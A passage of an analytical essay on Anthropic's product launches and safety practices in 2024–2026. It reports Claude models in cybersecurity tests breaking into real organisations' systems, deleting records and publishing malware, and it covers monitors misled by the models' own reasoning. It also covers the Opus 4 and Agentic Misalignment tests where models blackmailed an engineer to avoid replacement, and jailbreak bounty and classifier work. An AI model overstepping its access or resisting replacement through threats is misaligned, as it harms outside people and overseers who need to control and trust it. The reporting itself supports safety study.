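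These are good reasons to trust Fable 5 with programming tasks whose results stay in a test environment until someone looks at them. Krieger also let Claude read a bug report in Slack, prepare a fix and reply from his account to the person who reported it, identifying itself as "Mike's Claude". He had added disclaimers, but a colleague would still receive the message before he had reviewed it.

### The cybersecurity test incidents

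In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. The tests required the models to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, at least as long as one of Krieger's overnight tasks.

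Claude Opus 4.7 identified a company it had reached as real but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5, which is in the same model class as Fable 5, the model Krieger had praised, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most reruns started from points in the same transcript.

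Anthropic identified two faults. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept trying to solve the task even when doing so could cause harm. The second fault is uncomfortably close to the persistence that makes an agent useful when a tool fails. The company found no attempt to hide what had happened and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, since these models were instructed to attack something and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of its released products.

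In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated, because Claude kept saying so in its written reasoning. By September, it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Some of its automated monitors also relied on the model's reasoning, which they read after the event, and Mythos 5's account would have led them to classify the incident as causing no real harm. This supports Krieger's refusal to accept Claude's word that its code works, and it suggests applying the same rule to Claude's claims about where it is and what it has permission to do.

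Anthropic believes a correctly isolated test environment would have prevented these four incidents. That explanation does not cover a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, because its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In a simulated version of the incident, later models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic was cautious about how far that result applied to the real world.

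Krieger's routine would catch many ordinary failures before they reached users, such as a broken screen, a missing feature or a poor design that nobody had chosen. It would probably have caught the 36-hour timer, because anyone testing the alarm would have seen that it didn't exist. But the speech recording would have passed, because the audio worked and a screenshot would not have shown the text leaving the product. When an agent deletes a company's records or publishes software that others install, the harm is done before there is anything to review. Once somebody notices, the responsible person can only explain the harm and help repair it. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

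Such actions need a control that works before or during the task, such as a ban, a permission request or a classifier that can block the next step. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. The classifier it uses to block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Agents also need a reliable way to give up. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

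## Testing, delaying and withdrawing a release

Anthropic can also look for irreversible harm earlier, before anyone outside the company uses a model. Krieger argues for this starting from his experience at Instagram, where he could wait. When an app has ten users, he told Hard Fork, the team only needs to find out whether "there's a there there". Instagram's worst problems came once it was large enough to mirror society. He thought he and Systrom might have designed the moderation differently if they had imagined everybody using the app, but at the time that hardly felt like the right question.

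A single user can do grave harm with a capable AI model. Krieger said this was why Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy, since it would take only one person misusing Claude to cause a biological attack. A small launch makes it less likely that the users include such a person, but it doesn't limit what they could do. Research previews are therefore useful for finding features that confuse people, but far too risky as a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

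Many of AI's possible harms do grow with use, though. Nobody can measure in a laboratory how several million people will come to depend on a chatbot that remembers them. Krieger's Instagram experience still applies to those harms, and Anthropic has to keep watching for them after the launch.

### Two launches in 2024

In Krieger's second week at Anthropic, its researchers published a paper on Claude's inner workings. They had found a pattern of activity inside the model, called a feature, that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude answered as if it were the bridge, and might reply to "How are you?" by saying it felt International Orange. Someone suggested on Slack, almost offhand, that Anthropic release this version, and about 24 hours later it was on the website.

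Krieger told The Verge that the team still ran "a whole battery of safety evals" on Golden Gate Claude in a day, and that nobody questioned whether to do so. A day was enough because the model was a variant of an existing one, whereas new models need longer tests. The team also considered a risk specific to this model: people associate the Golden Gate Bridge with suicide, so the team wanted to make sure the model did not steer anyone towards it. Anthropic took the model down after about two days.

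The suicide check is the most useful detail, because someone had to think about how this joke might affect a particular user. But Krieger called the example trivial. The product made no money, the tests didn't delay anyone, and he didn't say what the tests found.

Anthropic delayed the launch of shared Artifacts by a week and a half. Artifacts, which are unrelated to Krieger's old news app, are documents, web pages and small programs that Claude makes alongside a chat. The new feature would let users publish them on the web, which made it Anthropic's first product with any social element. Krieger was excited and wanted to ship it, but the team had to work out whether people had usernames, how a reader could report something, how Anthropic would take it down or limit its spread, and whether company accounts needed different rules from personal ones.

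This is better evidence of his priorities, since he wanted to release the feature and accepted the wait. But it was an easy case, because he had dealt with shared content at Instagram for almost ten years and so knew what was missing and roughly how to build it. We can't tell from either launch what he would do about a six-month delay, or about a fault that nobody knew how to fix.

### Why Anthropic stacks its safeguards

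Krieger's layers of moderation are training, the system prompt and the trust and safety team. The team deals with whatever the first two don't prevent, including harmful pages that users publish and answers that reproduce copyrighted text.

The team also watches for sudden spikes in a business customer's traffic and may ask the customer to explain them. Krieger brought this idea from Instagram, where a network of accounts acting together stood out, while a single troublemaker looked much like any other commenter.

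Anthropic's head of trust and safety calls its layered safeguards the "Swiss cheese method". Every slice has holes, and something harmful gets through only where the holes line up. If each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten, and the misses are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same requests because the same disguise works on each, one in ten still gets through. A new layer therefore helps most when it works differently from the others. For example, a trained refusal depends on how Claude reads a request, while a person looking at a week of traffic may see a pattern that no single conversation contains.

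The layers also differ in when they act. The early ones have to prevent most of the irreversible harm, such as harm from dangerous biological advice.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the new model's tests. In one test, Claude played an assistant at a fictional company, with access to company emails. Some emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace Claude, and others revealed that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

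According to the system card, Claude threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. The testers had built the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When they gave it more choices, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

Krieger discussed the result on Hard Fork the following week. He called such behaviours "bugs rather than features" and the scenario "very contrived". Anthropic could respond by training the model further, by adding classifiers to stop the behaviour, or by not giving the model the tools it would need.

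Withholding tools is the most dependable remedy, because a model can't send a threat without a way to send messages. Product teams will like this remedy least, since Cowork and Duet are useful largely because they can read and send messages. That access also carries a risk, as an employee's inbox may well contain something embarrassing. A classifier keeps the tools available but has to detect threats written in polite business prose. Further training deals with the cause, if it works, but a model might learn to behave well in this one scenario and still behave badly in another.

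"Bug" is a fair word for behaviour that nobody wanted, but there was no faulty line of code to find and correct, as there usually is in ordinary software. When one of the hosts said this must make it hard to build products on top of the models, Krieger agreed, and said it also made the products interesting. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 anyway, though the result gave the company something to train against and made the problem public.

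Asked whether rival models would do the same, Krieger first said "we don't know", then said he suspected they would. He reasoned that all large models learn from the same published writing about how to behave. The next month, Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In a similar scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

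Krieger's guess was therefore largely right, but there were exceptions. In versions of the scenario that the researchers adapted for them, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed in 12 percent of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 9 percent. Those figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, but they suggest that learning from human writing doesn't inevitably lead to such behaviour. The researchers knew of no case of it in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it said it thought the situation was real (55 percent) than when it said it was in a test (6.5 percent), so the result is hard to dismiss as play-acting.

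By 2026, Anthropic was reporting a broader measure of misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, it said an automated assessment had found a low level of such behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. This overall score can't be compared with the 84 percent, because it averages over many situations. It also gave little indication of Mythos 5's part in the cybersecurity test incidents that Anthropic disclosed the next month.

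### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, went first to the approved organisations.

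Fable 5's main new protection was a set of classifiers. If they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and they flagged requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The company also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

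Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic said it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them.

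Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and so most biology questions went to the weaker model. This made the product less useful to biologists but let Anthropic release it sooner, whereas the Artifacts team had waited until its product was ready.

Fable 5 was available for three days. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. On Friday 12 June, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *AI+* (2026), officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. A written order that afternoon used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

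Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously. But Anthropic's source said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had explicitly approved its release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that other public models could do what the report showed, and that recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process.

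Several outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. By that Sunday, more than 40 people in the field had signed a letter against the restrictions. The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question, although much of it comes from Anthropic itself. An approval given before launch also doesn't settle whether officials were right to act on something they learned afterwards.

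Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The company also promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards. But the order had been about foreign nationals, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed that concern.

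Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily people can find it. Such a scale might have prevented a crisis over a minor finding. It would also let the companies that sell the models set the criteria for when a government should worry about a jailbreak.

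Anthropic was obeying an order it opposed, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of whether the company would pull a product voluntarily. Its decision in April to hold Mythos Preview back from the public is better evidence, since no order required it.

### Warnings and marketing

Krieger spoke at a conference in San Francisco on 18 June, while both models were unavailable. In its episode description, Big Technology, the podcast that hosted him, summarised him as insisting that Anthropic's safety warnings were "material rather than marketing". The description is good evidence of his position, but not of his words or reasons.

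The sceptics' case rests largely on timing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from calling a model too disruptive for general release to selling a public version in less than three months. When a company says its product is dangerously powerful, customers also notice the claim that it is powerful. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the experts' letter, spoke at the same conference as Krieger. *AI Budget Increases, Fable’s Potential, AI’s Cyber Frontier* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported his view that Mythos was the best public model at finding bugs but not unprecedented. Stamos thought the real breakthrough had come a year earlier, with Opus 4 and the GPT-5 series.

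The technology analyst Ben Thompson took a more mixed view in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. He sympathised with the cynics, but he found Fable 5 extremely impressive and could believe that the cautious rollout was justified. He thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments, which also suit the business very well. For example, Anthropic says its 30-day data rule is needed to catch attackers and that it will not train on the data, but Thompson expects it to do so eventually because the data is so valuable.

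A warning can be both true and good for sales, so asking whether a company is sincere is less useful than asking how the warning hurt its business. Anthropic turned away ordinary customers for Mythos Preview and annoyed Fable 5's users by blocking harmless questions. A company interested only in marketing would have avoided both, which supports Krieger's side but doesn't establish that the danger was as large as Anthropic said.

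### The charge of racing

A careful launch limits the harm that one model does to the public, but it does not address critics' objection that Anthropic should not be hurrying to build the next one. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

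The launch of Fable 5 had already given these critics an example. Its system card, which Stratechery quotes, said Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards. The company had therefore made Fable 5 less effective when customers used it to develop leading language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and did not plan to tell affected users. After objections, Anthropic began openly sending such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The limit applied to customers, and Anthropic continued to use Claude in its own AI research.

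Dario Amodei had answered a similar charge in October. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin had listed actions that he thought inconsistent with Anthropic's mission, including $500 billion in computing deals, the weaker pause commitment and Claude's growing role in AI development. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei called his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. He argued that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He admitted some mistakes but also listed costly choices in Anthropic's defence, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests strictly.

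Those choices are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. But even if every one of them were sincere, Anthropic could still be criticized for fueling a race, because a conscientious company in the lead still gives its rivals a reason to hurry. To answer that criticism, Anthropic's example would have to improve its rivals' safeguards more than its progress speeds up their work, and there is little evidence that it does. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers in late June, but Axios reports that it did so because the government asked. Mowshowitz thought a company could be the best available and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

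Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI also no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Its pause on general releases, reported within a week, goes further than any delay Krieger has described. The pause alone does not stop Anthropic from training stronger models or using them in its own research.

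Krieger does not appear to have responded publicly to the statement or to the employees' fears. The outcome affects his group at Labs, whose job is to find out what people could do with the next model.
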